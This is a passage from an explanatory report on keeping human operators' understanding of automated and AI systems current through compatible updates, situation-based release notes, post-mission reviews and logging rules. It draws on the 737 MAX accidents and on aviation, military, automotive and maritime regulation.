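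These numbers are what to expect when the two versions' errors are independent. The new software fails on one in ten of the cases the old version got right and one in ten of those it got wrong.

A less accurate update can therefore be the better choice for a while. If the developers released software that was right on 85 cases and introduced no new errors, the team would score 96 with the operator's old habits and 97 once she knew the new limits. The 90-case version would score eight lower than this until she learned its limits and one higher afterward, so each case she handled with outdated habits would take eight later cases to make up for.

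### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with the assembly-line game they had used to study error boundaries. Each player judged 150 objects with Marvin's advice. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent.

For some players, Marvin's mistakes stayed within the same boundary. For others, the boundary shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so the update caused no new errors. The remaining players got an incompatible update, whose boundary included objects Marvin had previously judged correctly.

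Compatible updates improved the team's score. Teams given the incompatible update scored lower than teams whose Marvin had never improved, because players had to learn a new boundary. The compatible and incompatible boundaries each involved three features, up from two, so rule length doesn't explain the difference.

A player who accepted every recommendation would have earned nothing on average before the update and one cent per object after it, so any of these updates would have helped someone with no mental model of Marvin. How an update affected players therefore depended heavily on the habits they had already formed. Their performance eventually stabilized, but a supervisor who gets less feedback than they did could keep her old habits much longer.

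### Training a system to keep its strengths

Developers usually train a model by minimising a loss, L, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the right answer. An ordinary loss takes no account of the previous version, so a new error costs the same as an old one. Bansal and colleagues added a term that they call dissonance, D:

L_c = L + λ · D

D equals L for training examples that the old version got right and zero for all others. When λ is 1, a mistake by the new version counts twice as much if the old version got that example right. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs, but this pushes it to copy the old version's mistakes too.

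They then simulated updates to programs that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, training the old versions on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000. Without the penalty, compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 percent, although every new version was better overall at telling the two outcomes apart. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so routine updates may be more compatible. With the penalty, compatibility rose at first with little loss of performance, but raising it further reduced performance noticeably more.

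An update with a poor compatibility score can also be harmless to a particular operator, if it introduces errors only in cases where she never relied on the system. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the person trusts the system. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the penalty to individual users. Choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 13 percent on average, but results varied widely, and some variants made it worse.

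Personalised updates seem a poor fit for vehicles that several people supervise. If each operator had her own version of the drone's software, a colleague's warning about fog might not apply to hers, and a joint debriefing could mislead some of the operators. For a shared fleet, it makes more sense to find out where most operators rely on the system and protect those cases first when updating it.

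### What pilots knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 as the successor to the 737 Next Generation. It had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed after a false reading triggered MCAS, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157.

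Much of what is known about the information pilots received comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. In July 2014 Boeing described MCAS to Southwest Airlines on two slides of a 75-page presentation. In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority and let it act at lower speeds. A few hours later the company asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote that the function was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. The FAA approved the request. The investigators found no evidence showing whether he knew of the redesign.

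He used "transparent" to mean that crews would not notice MCAS, which is the opposite of display transparency. Most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed. The head of the Indonesian investigation said that neither the manual nor crew training covered it, as PBS reported in *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

Boeing expected pilots to manage without this knowledge by recognising a wrong MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser (a tail control surface moving when it shouldn't) and following the procedure for one. But the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, quoted in the House report, found that Boeing had not examined how all the alerts that could accompany the failure would affect pilots. On the two accident flights, the combination of alerts did not prompt the crews to start the procedure immediately. MCAS activated more than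 20 times in about six minutes on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. These separate bursts may have looked less like a runaway than one continuous movement would have.

The pilots could perceive the alerts and the dropping nose, but understanding them was harder because it required knowing that the aircraft had a function that could turn one bad sensor reading into repeated nose-down commands. A mental model formed on the older aircraft would not have included that link. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, described interactions between aircraft and crew that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

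According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in 2012 whether pilots with training or knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough. Later internal documents recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and a catastrophic outcome if the pilot took more than ten. Boeing gave the failure a less severe rating on the condition that pilots had training to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. The rating therefore depended on pilots recognising the problem, even though the manual left out the function they might have to recognise.

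The August 2018 edition of Lion Air's manual also incorrectly described the alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle sensors as working. Boeing had known for a year that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, and had drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A pilot who believed the manual could have taken the missing alert as a sign that the sensors agreed, much as a silent position alarm reassured the officers of the Royal Majesty.

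Better information might not have saved either flight. MCAS was publicly known before the Ethiopian crash, and Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations that the pilot did not counter, the control column became too heavy to move. Telling pilots about MCAS would have given them a better chance of understanding the failure, but the design also needed to change because it depended on one sensor.

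### Differences training

Pilots who move to a new variant of an aircraft they already fly take formal differences training. It covers only how the two variants differ, so a 737 NG pilot does not have to learn the MAX from the beginning. The FAA grades this training from level A, which a pilot can complete by reading, to level E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft. Level B allows computer-based courses and needs no simulator.

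This is an efficient way to update a mental model, but it depends on a complete list of differences. Boeing aimed for level B from the start of the MAX programme. AirInsight quotes the House report on a 2011 contract under which Boeing would have owed Southwest a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the NG. Such a contract gives a company a financial reason to describe a difference as too small to mention. People who don't pay for the training, such as instructors and the operators themselves, should therefore help decide what operators need to hear.

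The MAX also shows why a list needs revisiting late in development. A function that designers expect to act only in extreme conditions may seem safe to leave out, but that judgement no longer holds once they widen the conditions. On the MAX, that change and the request to delete the references came on the same day.

### Explaining an update to an operator

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how a system can respond to a person's mental model by behaving as she expects or by explaining itself to change what she expects. Developers have the same two options when they update a system. The training penalty keeps the updated system closer to the operator's expectations, and explanation must cover the remaining differences. Bansal and colleagues also saw the two approaches as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves users less to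 relearn.

Model reconciliation is easier after an update than in an ordinary review. The reviewer usually has to guess what the operator believes, but after an update the reviewer can reasonably assume that she expects the system to behave like the old version, which the developers can still run. This assumption is wrong if she misunderstood the old version or missed an earlier update. The reviewer can check it before explaining anything by asking her two or three questions about what the system will do.

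Developers can list the differences between two versions by running both on the same recorded missions. The list should start with cases that the old version handled and the new one fails, followed by cases that the update fixed, and then cases in which both succeed but behave differently enough to startle an operator. Operators don't need to be told about internal changes that affect none of these cases.

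If 100 replayed missions show no new failures, the true failure rate in such missions could still be about 3 percent, since a system with that rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 100 without failing. Replays can also miss failures in the rare conditions that operators most need to be told about, because recordings contain few examples of them.

**Notes organised by situation.** Release notes usually follow the structure of the software, as in "Retrained the detector on low-contrast images and added a visibility estimate", instead of describing conditions that the operator can recognise. Suppose this is the update that the fog review asked for, and that the retrained detector has become worse at finding boats in glare. The same update could read:

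| What you see | Old version | New version | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun glaring on the water | Usually found boats | Often misses them | Search these stretches yourself |
| Fog hiding the far bank | Missed boats without warning | Warns that it can't see | Take over when it warns you, and keep checking the view every ten minutes for now |
| Clear weather, no glare | Reliable | Reliable | Leave it in control |

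The note lists glare first because, under her old rule, she would leave the drone alone on a clear evening. It keeps the ten-minute check because the warning is new, and dropping a precaution too late does less harm than dropping it too early. The last row shows which part of her knowledge still holds. Without it, an operator who hears that "the detector has changed" may start taking over everywhere.

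In a **side-by-side replay**, the reviewer plays a recording of a sunny evening, stops it before the drone reaches a boat, and asks the operator what the drone will do. He then shows her what the old and new versions did with the same images. If she predicted that the drone would find the boat, she sees her prediction fail, which should be harder to dismiss than a line in a table. He should also show a foggy flight and an ordinary clear one, so that she doesn't conclude that the new version is worse overall.

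Replay is useful for comparing the two versions only until the new one makes a different decision. After that, the new version would have flown somewhere else, so the old recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen. The rest of the comparison requires a simulator.

As with any lesson from a review, a test should come after a delay, and it should include glare without announcing it.

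### Small updates add up

Updates that each seem too small to brief operators on can add up to a large change. If each version correctly handles 97 percent of the cases that the previous version got right, and developers never repair what breaks, then after ten updates the system handles only 74 percent of the cases that the first version did (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). Developers do make repairs, so the loss would normally be smaller. But an operator who returns from a year's leave after missing all ten updates will find only the last one described in the latest release notes.

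An operator needs to know how the current version differs from the one she last trained on. An organisation can make that comparison only if it keeps old versions in working order and records which version each operator knows.

This is harder with cars because drivers have no instructor and no roster. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues cited Tesla's over-the-air Autopilot updates as an example of the problem. The software may change overnight, and an owner may dismiss the on-screen notice and drive to work using the new version. Beggiato's simulator study followed drivers as they learned a cruise control system that didn't change, so it cannot show how they would have coped with a new version halfway through. A short message when the driver first meets an affected situation might work better than a full list of changes before the drive, as long as it arrives early enough to be read safely.

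A company can change the language model inside an AI agent without changing what users see on the screen. The new model may ask fewer questions before acting, or interpret a familiar instruction differently. Users can save a few past tasks with known good results and rerun them after each change, paying most attention to the kinds of task they no longer check.

### When the work changes around the system

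An operator's knowledge can go out of date even when the software has not changed. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that worked with AI agents over long periods, mostly through shared files. The study found that goals and plans can stay on file while their meaning for the current work changes. An agent that retrieves an old plan may follow it exactly even though the team no longer does.

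One group of researchers describes a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts away from it and has to rebuild it. They suggest rebuilding at "consequential moments", when acting on an outdated understanding would matter. The framework draws on two studies of teams and the researchers' own experience with agents, including interviews and observed sessions with a four-person group in a scientific team. They have not yet tested whether following it prevents mistakes, and the teams they studied did office and research work instead of supervising vehicles.

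The distinction between keeping a record and keeping it valid applies to reviews. The drone operator's rule about the far bank is still in her briefing file after the update, and it is clearly written, but it does not cover glare. Lindley and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that giving agents files of background information raised costs and did not generally improve their success, so adding notes to the file is not an obvious remedy.

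Each filed rule could include the software version and type of mission it came from, along with the reason for it. After an update, or when a new type of mission is introduced, a reviewer would then reexamine the rule and keep, change or delete it. The reason would show the reviewer what to check. For example, "take over in fog, because the drone doesn't measure visibility" needs another look as soon as the drone does measure it. Without the reason, the rule could stay in the file for years.

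### Systems that learn in use

Some systems keep learning while they operate, so there is no fixed version to explain. Endsley proposes relying more on live displays. The National Academies expect that operators will also need more explanations to follow the system's reasoning as it changes, and note that there may be little time for training.

If a drone learns overnight from Monday's flight, an explanation on Tuesday of why it ignored a faint signal may be accurate for that flight but already out of date. The log should therefore include a copy of the system as it was during the flight, and the reviewer should run the same scene through the current system before the operator treats the explanation as a general rule.

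The simplest remedy is to stop the system learning between releases. It can still collect data in use, but developers test the changes and install them together, so operators have one version to learn at a time. The drawback is that the system adapts more slowly to new conditions. An organisation might accept that for a drone's rules about when to turn back, but allow continuous learning for behaviour that has little effect on safety, such as how the drone smooths its turns.

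If the system must learn during use, an explanation can cover what stays constant. The operator may be unable to tell exactly how cautious the drone is this week, but she can learn that it becomes less cautious after a run of uneventful flights and that it is never allowed to descend below 50 metres. Knowing the pattern lets her predict which way the drone's caution will change. The altitude limit holds however much the drone learns, provided that the developers enforce it outside the part that learns.

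Developers can also run the system through a fixed set of test situations every night. The compatibility score then compares today's system with a copy saved at the operator's last briefing. Comparing it only with yesterday's system would hide slow drift, since each day's change could be tiny. When the system begins to fail in a situation that operators normally leave to it, the next briefing should open with that situation, or developers should restore the saved copy until there is time for a briefing.

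Drones that learn separately gradually stop behaving alike. A supervisor of four would then need four mental models, and what the supervisor learns from one drone's debriefing might not be true of the other three. If the drones shared what they learned at set times, they would stay similar, but anything one drone learned wrongly would spread to all of them.

The surroundings can change as well. The National Academies use the term "concept drift" for systems meeting contexts they were not trained for. A drone trained on summer rivers may fail among ice floes even though its software has not changed, and the operator will get no release note to warn her. She may be the first to see the ice, so she needs to know which conditions the drone's training covered as well as which failures testing has already found.

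## Explanation and review in aviation, military, road and maritime operations

Airlines, armed forces, car makers and shipping companies all record what their automated systems do, but they differ in who learns from the records. Airline pilots often hear what their flight data showed, while private drivers almost never do. Operators also differ in how much time they have to step in. An operator with ten seconds to act has to rely on what she already believes about the system, so lessons from earlier missions matter most in the jobs that leave the least time for explanation.

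### Aviation

Pilots supervise autopilots and flight management computers. They may have many minutes to sort out a problem at cruising altitude but only seconds near the ground. Air traffic controllers are starting to work with AI that gives them advice, which they can usually ignore if they are unsure.

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) analysed an assistant for control towers at single-runway airports that suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off. If an arriving aircraft speeds up and leaves too little time for a departure, the assistant swaps the two and marks the change on the controller's screen, and the controller can then ask for the reason. In the first trial, some participants missed the arrows that marked a change.

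The team also considered what would happen if one controller relieved another while the order was changing. The incoming controller would have to understand the situation at once, so the team concluded that the handover checklist should include a short briefing on the assistant. This recommendation came from a design exercise, not a measurement of controllers' awareness, but the briefing would be easy to add. A similar checklist item could have helped the second officer of the Royal Majesty, who took over without hearing about the unconfirmed buoy.

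The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority it has. In Kirwan and colleagues' reading of its 2023 guidance, the scale runs from tools that support a person, through agents that carry out tasks and negotiate with human colleagues, to systems in which no person can intervene. The guidance separates explanations for pilots and controllers at work from explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators. Explanations at work have to suit the urgency of the situation, and users should be able to ask for more detail. Explanations for the second group can be longer and more technical because they are read during development or after the flight.

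That division is sensible, but a pilot who wants to understand yesterday's flight doesn't fit neatly into either group. She has time to read more than a cockpit message, but an engineer's account of the software would be of little use to her. EASA's guidance is also not law. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Airlines already have a way to review ordinary flights. International standards and EU rules require them to run flight-data monitoring on aeroplanes with a take-off mass above 27,000 kg, while the equivalent US programme is voluntary. Software scans the recorded data for events outside set limits, such as an unusually steep approach, and analysts examine them. At many airlines, a trusted colleague can then contact the crew in confidence. The EU rules require the programme to be non-punitive.

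Unlike a reporting system, flight-data monitoring also covers flights on which nobody noticed a problem. The data can show which mode the autopilot was in, but not which mode the pilots thought it was in. A confidential conversation with the pilots is therefore the part of the review most likely to find an error in their mental model.

### Military operations

A military operator may supervise one drone or work in a headquarters, approving recommendations from software that tracks many units at once. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to assess how much confidence tests can justify in AI agents that help commanders direct their forces.

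Richard and colleagues give several reasons why such agents are hard to supervise. An agent that remembers earlier tasks may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it. Agents can also pass work to one another, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. Officers must keep pace with the system's recommendations, so they have the least time for each one when events move fastest. Richard and colleagues conclude that operators need continual updates to their mental models, and that training them once is not enough.

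One of their scenarios involves a system that keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of units changes. Officers may approve more of its recommendations because the recommendations have improved or because approving them has become a habit, and the approval rate alone does not show which. Suppose an officer receives 200 recommendations in a day, of which 10 are wrong, and approves 190. Her approval rate is 95 percent whether she rejected the 10 wrong ones or rejected 10 good ones and approved every wrong one.

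Richard and colleagues therefore advise recording when and why operators reject a recommendation. These records would help a reviewer learn what an operator believes about the system. But the reviewer should also check a sample of approvals, because any errors the operator missed will be among them.

The paper identifies supervision as a problem but leaves the question of how well people can do it to experiments with human operators. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on a system appropriately until testers have established how well the system performs. For uncertainties that testing can't remove, they propose naming someone responsible and setting conditions under which the evidence for using the system is no longer valid.

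US weapons policy is more specific about what operators should understand. The 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. It also requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and calls for periodic review of that training and doctrine. The directive covers autonomy in weapon systems, so it does not apply to unarmed reconnaissance drones.

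Armed forces also routinely use after-action reviews in training. They could add questions about an autonomous system's decisions to these reviews without introducing a new kind of meeting. Getting the system's records to the unit in time for the review is harder, especially when the developer is a private company.

### Cars and remote assistance

Driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. The driver may have a second or two to correct a mistake, or no time at all if the system gives no sign of trouble. Automated lane-keeping systems approved under UN Regulation No. 157, which take over the driving in certain conditions, allow more time. After signalling the driver to resume control, they must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car safely.

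US investigators have repeatedly found that drivers misunderstood what their cars could do. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had relied on the system too much and had not understood its limitations. It also faulted Tesla's design, which let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use the system on roads it was not meant for.

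The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, later reviewed 956 reported crashes in a broader investigation of Autopilot. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency described a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. By then, Tesla had issued a recall that added warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. Those measures can get drivers to look at the road, but drivers don't learn from them which situations the car handles badly.

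Ordinary event-data recorders in the US store data such as speed and braking from the last seconds before a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens this period from 5 seconds to 20. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a separate recorder logs when the automated system was on, when it issued a takeover request and when the driver took over, so investigators can establish who was driving. Neither recorder shows what the driver expected, and private drivers have nobody to go through the data with them after an ordinary trip.

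In remote assistance, a driverless car drives itself and sends a help request to a person in an office when it can't interpret a scene. This differs from remote driving, where a person steers the car directly and has to cope with delays in the video. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, a remote assistant usually has time to study the scene, though other traffic may be waiting behind the car.

The assistant is at a disadvantage because she has not followed the journey. For example, a car might stop at some traffic cones and ask whether it may use the left lane. The assistant sees an empty lane and says yes. But the cones are there because the lane floods, and the car can't judge the depth of water. The question was about the cones, so she had no reason to look for water. If she had known of the car's weakness from an earlier review, she could have checked for water before answering.

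Companies are well placed to run such reviews because they employ the assistants and can record each request and answer. They can check whether the car then did what the assistant expected, and replay misleading requests for the whole team. They have much less opportunity to do this with people who buy a car.

### Ships and remote operations centres

People now control or supervise some ships' functions from remote operations centres, usually on land. The operator of a large ship in open water may have several minutes before the ship reaches a hazard, but may need much of that time to understand the situation. Research summarised in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) suggests that taking over a highly automated inland vessel can take more than 20 seconds even in a simple scenario. Officers surveyed about taking over on conventional merchant ships gave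 estimates on the order of minutes, including the time needed to reach the controls.

Christensen and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one. Their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. Both findings are important because companies hope eventually to have one person watch many ships.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The code is voluntary and took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

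The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Its definition of situational awareness closely follows Endsley's three levels. Under one provision, crew members and remote operators should have "ample time" and enough information to gain that awareness and take control. The provision doesn't specify a number of seconds, so companies will have to justify one for each ship and task.

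Under the code, every ship also needs an operational envelope, a description of what it can do and where. Each automated function has its own narrower set of conditions in which it should work, and it should detect when it has left them. If the ship as a whole leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state chosen in advance, such as holding its position, and be able to notify its operators.

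The envelope records the conditions in which designers expect the ship to operate safely, which may differ from those in which it actually does. If a ship fails to detect small boats in rain that its envelope permits, the operator needs to know. Reviews are one way to find such differences.

Remote operators should take part in validating a system before it receives its certificates. When a ship's hardware, software or management changes, the company should reconsider the document that describes how the ship will operate. In IMO's example, adding a second ship to a centre whose operators are approved to control only one may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval.

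Software should be explainable throughout its life, and the people involved should have an appropriate understanding of it. Logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions, and companies should keep them for at least 30 days. That minimum could be too short for learning from a long voyage. If the review follows a five-week voyage, the logs from the first few days may already have been deleted.

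Christensen and colleagues designed their system around a draft of the code. When the vessel meets something unusual, a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) selects a short, cautious path from a set that other software has already checked. The vessel follows this path until the operator takes over with a joystick.

The researchers tested the whole sequence five times in a harbour, using a flag that warns of divers in the water and triggering the alert by hand. In one run, the model identified the flag, warned that divers might be nearby and selected a slow route along the middle of the channel. Operators ashore thought aloud as they took control, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

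The operators needed to see at all times which mode the vessel was in and who had control. They found it hard to divide their attention between the map and the camera view, and wanted the hazard and the planned path drawn onto the camera view. They preferred short phrases to dense text. Knowing when the system had last detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it would also have helped them.

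Five sessions with one kind of hazard can suggest what to put on a screen, but they can't show how much the display improves awareness. Still, the preference for brief text agrees with the larger experiments on live displays. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path and explain its choice, so an operator who can take over in 20 seconds would have done so before the explanation appeared. She might read it only in a review.

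Another test, on 40 harbour scenes, showed why a review should consider the reason and the action separately. The best of the 2025 models scored an average of 0.87 out of 1 for understanding the scene. The best model at choosing a path picked one that human raters found acceptable in 68 percent of scenes, compared with 45 percent for staying put. The understanding and path scores measure different things, so the size of the gap between them means little. But in some cases a model described the hazard correctly and then chose a poor path, so an operator should not assume that a manoeuvre is as good as the description that accompanies it.

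Explanation can also start before a vessel leaves. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque et al., 2025) describes a tool that helps operators set up missions and explore alternative plans, with explanations of each plan. This suits underwater vehicles well because they are often out of contact once they dive. The tool was still in development, and the paper gives an example of its use but no results from operators.

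### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles concern recording and supervision.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after it goes on sale and monitor it in use.

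Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Whoever oversees the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

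Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, before the original deadline of 2 August. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws.

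Even then, the three articles will not apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Cars, unmanned aircraft and marine equipment come under separate EU laws. Future rules under those laws must take account of the Act's requirements on matters such as logging and oversight, but need not take account of Article 26. The Act can, however, apply directly to an AI system that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic.

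### Which rules get lessons to operators

A rule can require an organisation to keep a log for years without requiring anyone to discuss it with the operator. The table compares who receives an organisation's findings under the main rules.

| Rule | Legal force | Where findings go |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 376/2014 on reporting aviation occurrences | Binding | To authorities, and to staff when the organisation acts on an occurrence |
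| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Binding within the department | Into periodic reviews of training and doctrine |
| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | Binding where countries apply it | To whoever may see the recorder's data under national law |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary | Logs go to authorities and investigators on request |
| International Safety Management Code for shipping | Binding | Results of audits go to staff responsible for the area concerned |
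| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Risks and serious incidents go to providers and authorities |

The aviation regulation comes closest to requiring that lessons reach operators. Under Article 13, certified organisations must regularly tell their staff what they learned from occurrences that led to preventive or corrective action, and what action they took. In its guidance on flight-data monitoring, EASA also expects airlines to pass on lessons to the people concerned.

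The older shipping code, which has a similar purpose, requires companies to investigate accidents and hazardous situations and try to prevent them from happening again. The new code for autonomous ships supplements it, so a remote operations centre has to use its logs to help prevent recurrences as well as keep them for investigators.

But a company could satisfy any of the provisions described here by sending out a bulletin that few people understand. None of them requires the company to check whether operators' mental models have changed or whether their situation awareness is better on later missions, so an organisation that wants to know will have to add its own checks.

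### An operating cycle

The following cycle combines ideas from the experiments and practices described so far. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The example is an operator who supervises two cargo ships from shore.

1. **Brief on limits and changes.** At the start of the watch, a colleague spends five minutes on the ships' known limits, any software changes since she last worked with them and anything unresolved. She writes down one or two predictions, such as "In heavy rain it may miss small boats, but it will slow down."
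2. **Give live alerts for deviations.** The screen always shows each ship's mode and who has control. It alerts her in a few words when a ship leaves its planned behaviour or its tested conditions.
3. **Record what happened.** The system logs its inputs, choices and changes of mode. The operator can also press a button when something surprises her, which saves that part of the log from deletion.
4. **Hold a short review.** Within a few days, she and a reviewer spend 15 minutes comparing her predictions with what the ship did. If it kept its speed in heavy rain, they find out why before deciding what she should do next time.
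5. **Update the list of limits.** Besides the rule, its reason and the software version, each entry names the person responsible for it and the date by which that person must check it again.
6. **Check awareness later.** Some weeks afterwards, a trainer runs two simulator sessions with unannounced heavy rain, one to test her awareness and the other to see whether she takes over in time.

The results of the last step go into the next briefing. An operator who is wrong about the rain may need another explanation, but if most operators are wrong about it, the explanation probably needs rewriting, or the ship needs a better warning. An entry that has stayed on the list through several software releases is also a reason to change the machine, because every new operator will have to learn and remember it.

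A weekly 15-minute review with each of 12 operators takes three hours of the operators' time and three of the reviewer's, plus preparation. A centre that can't spare this time from other work could hold the reviews every other week, provided that it saves the relevant logs.

### Practical obstacles

Military staff move to new posts and civilian operators change jobs, often just as they have come to know a system well. Their successors inherit the list of its limits, but a newcomer who reads "take over in heavy rain" has not seen the ship fail to detect a boat. A small set of recordings, including some in which the ship handled difficult conditions well, can give newcomers some of that experience if they predict each outcome before seeing it.

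A manufacturer may refuse to explain how its detector works, and an armed force may classify what a sensor can see. Operators can often manage without the full explanation if they know in what conditions the system fails, how often it fails and what to do. For example, telling operators that a detector often misses small boats in heavy rain reveals little about its software. In military work, however, the conditions may also be secret, since an enemy could exploit them. A reviewer with the right clearance can then check the full record and write a version for each group of operators. The reviewer should test each version on an operator, because removing the secret details may also remove what the operator needs to recognise the problem.

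**Fear of blame.** An operator is less likely to admit that she misunderstood a system if her manager will use the admission against her. Flight-data monitoring programmes address this with non-punitive rules and a trusted colleague who acts as a go-between for the analysts and the crew. Other organisations can likewise separate learning reviews from disciplinary ones and leave names out of the list of the system's known limits. They should not promise complete secrecy, because investigators may have a legal right to the records. Company lawyers may prefer not to have a written list at all, since it could become evidence in court, but operators would then have to discover the same limits one by one.

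**Too many events.** Two ships can produce hundreds of alerts and changes of plan in a week, far more than anyone can review. Choosing the most frequent events would fill the time with things operators already know. A better rule is to give each event a priority

P = N × w × h

where N is the number of times it will probably happen again in the next three months, w is the share of operators who predict the system's behaviour wrongly, and h is the harm that one mistake could do. The figures here are invented, with harm on a scale from 1 to 100:

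| Event | N | w | h | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship slows down early in light rain | 60 | 10% | 1 | 6 |
| Ship takes a moored barge for part of the quay | 10 | 40% | 20 | 80 |
| Ship misses a small boat in heavy rain | 2 | 50% | 100 | 100 |

The missed boat has the highest priority although it is the rarest event. If only 5 percent of operators were wrong about it, its priority would fall to 10, and the reviewer could spend the time on the barge instead. To estimate w, the share of operators who are wrong about an event, the reviewer can show several operators a half-minute recording and ask what the ship will do. A small team will give only a rough estimate, and the reviewer should repeat the test every few months because people forget rare failures.

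The reviewer should examine every accident and serious near miss, whatever its score. He should also examine a random sample of missions in which nothing seemed to go wrong, because the formula can rank only events that a person or a program has noticed. If one in 50 of these uneventful missions contains an unnoticed failure, a reviewer who examines five a week has about a 64 percent chance of examining at least one such mission within ten weeks (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), though he may not recognise the failure.
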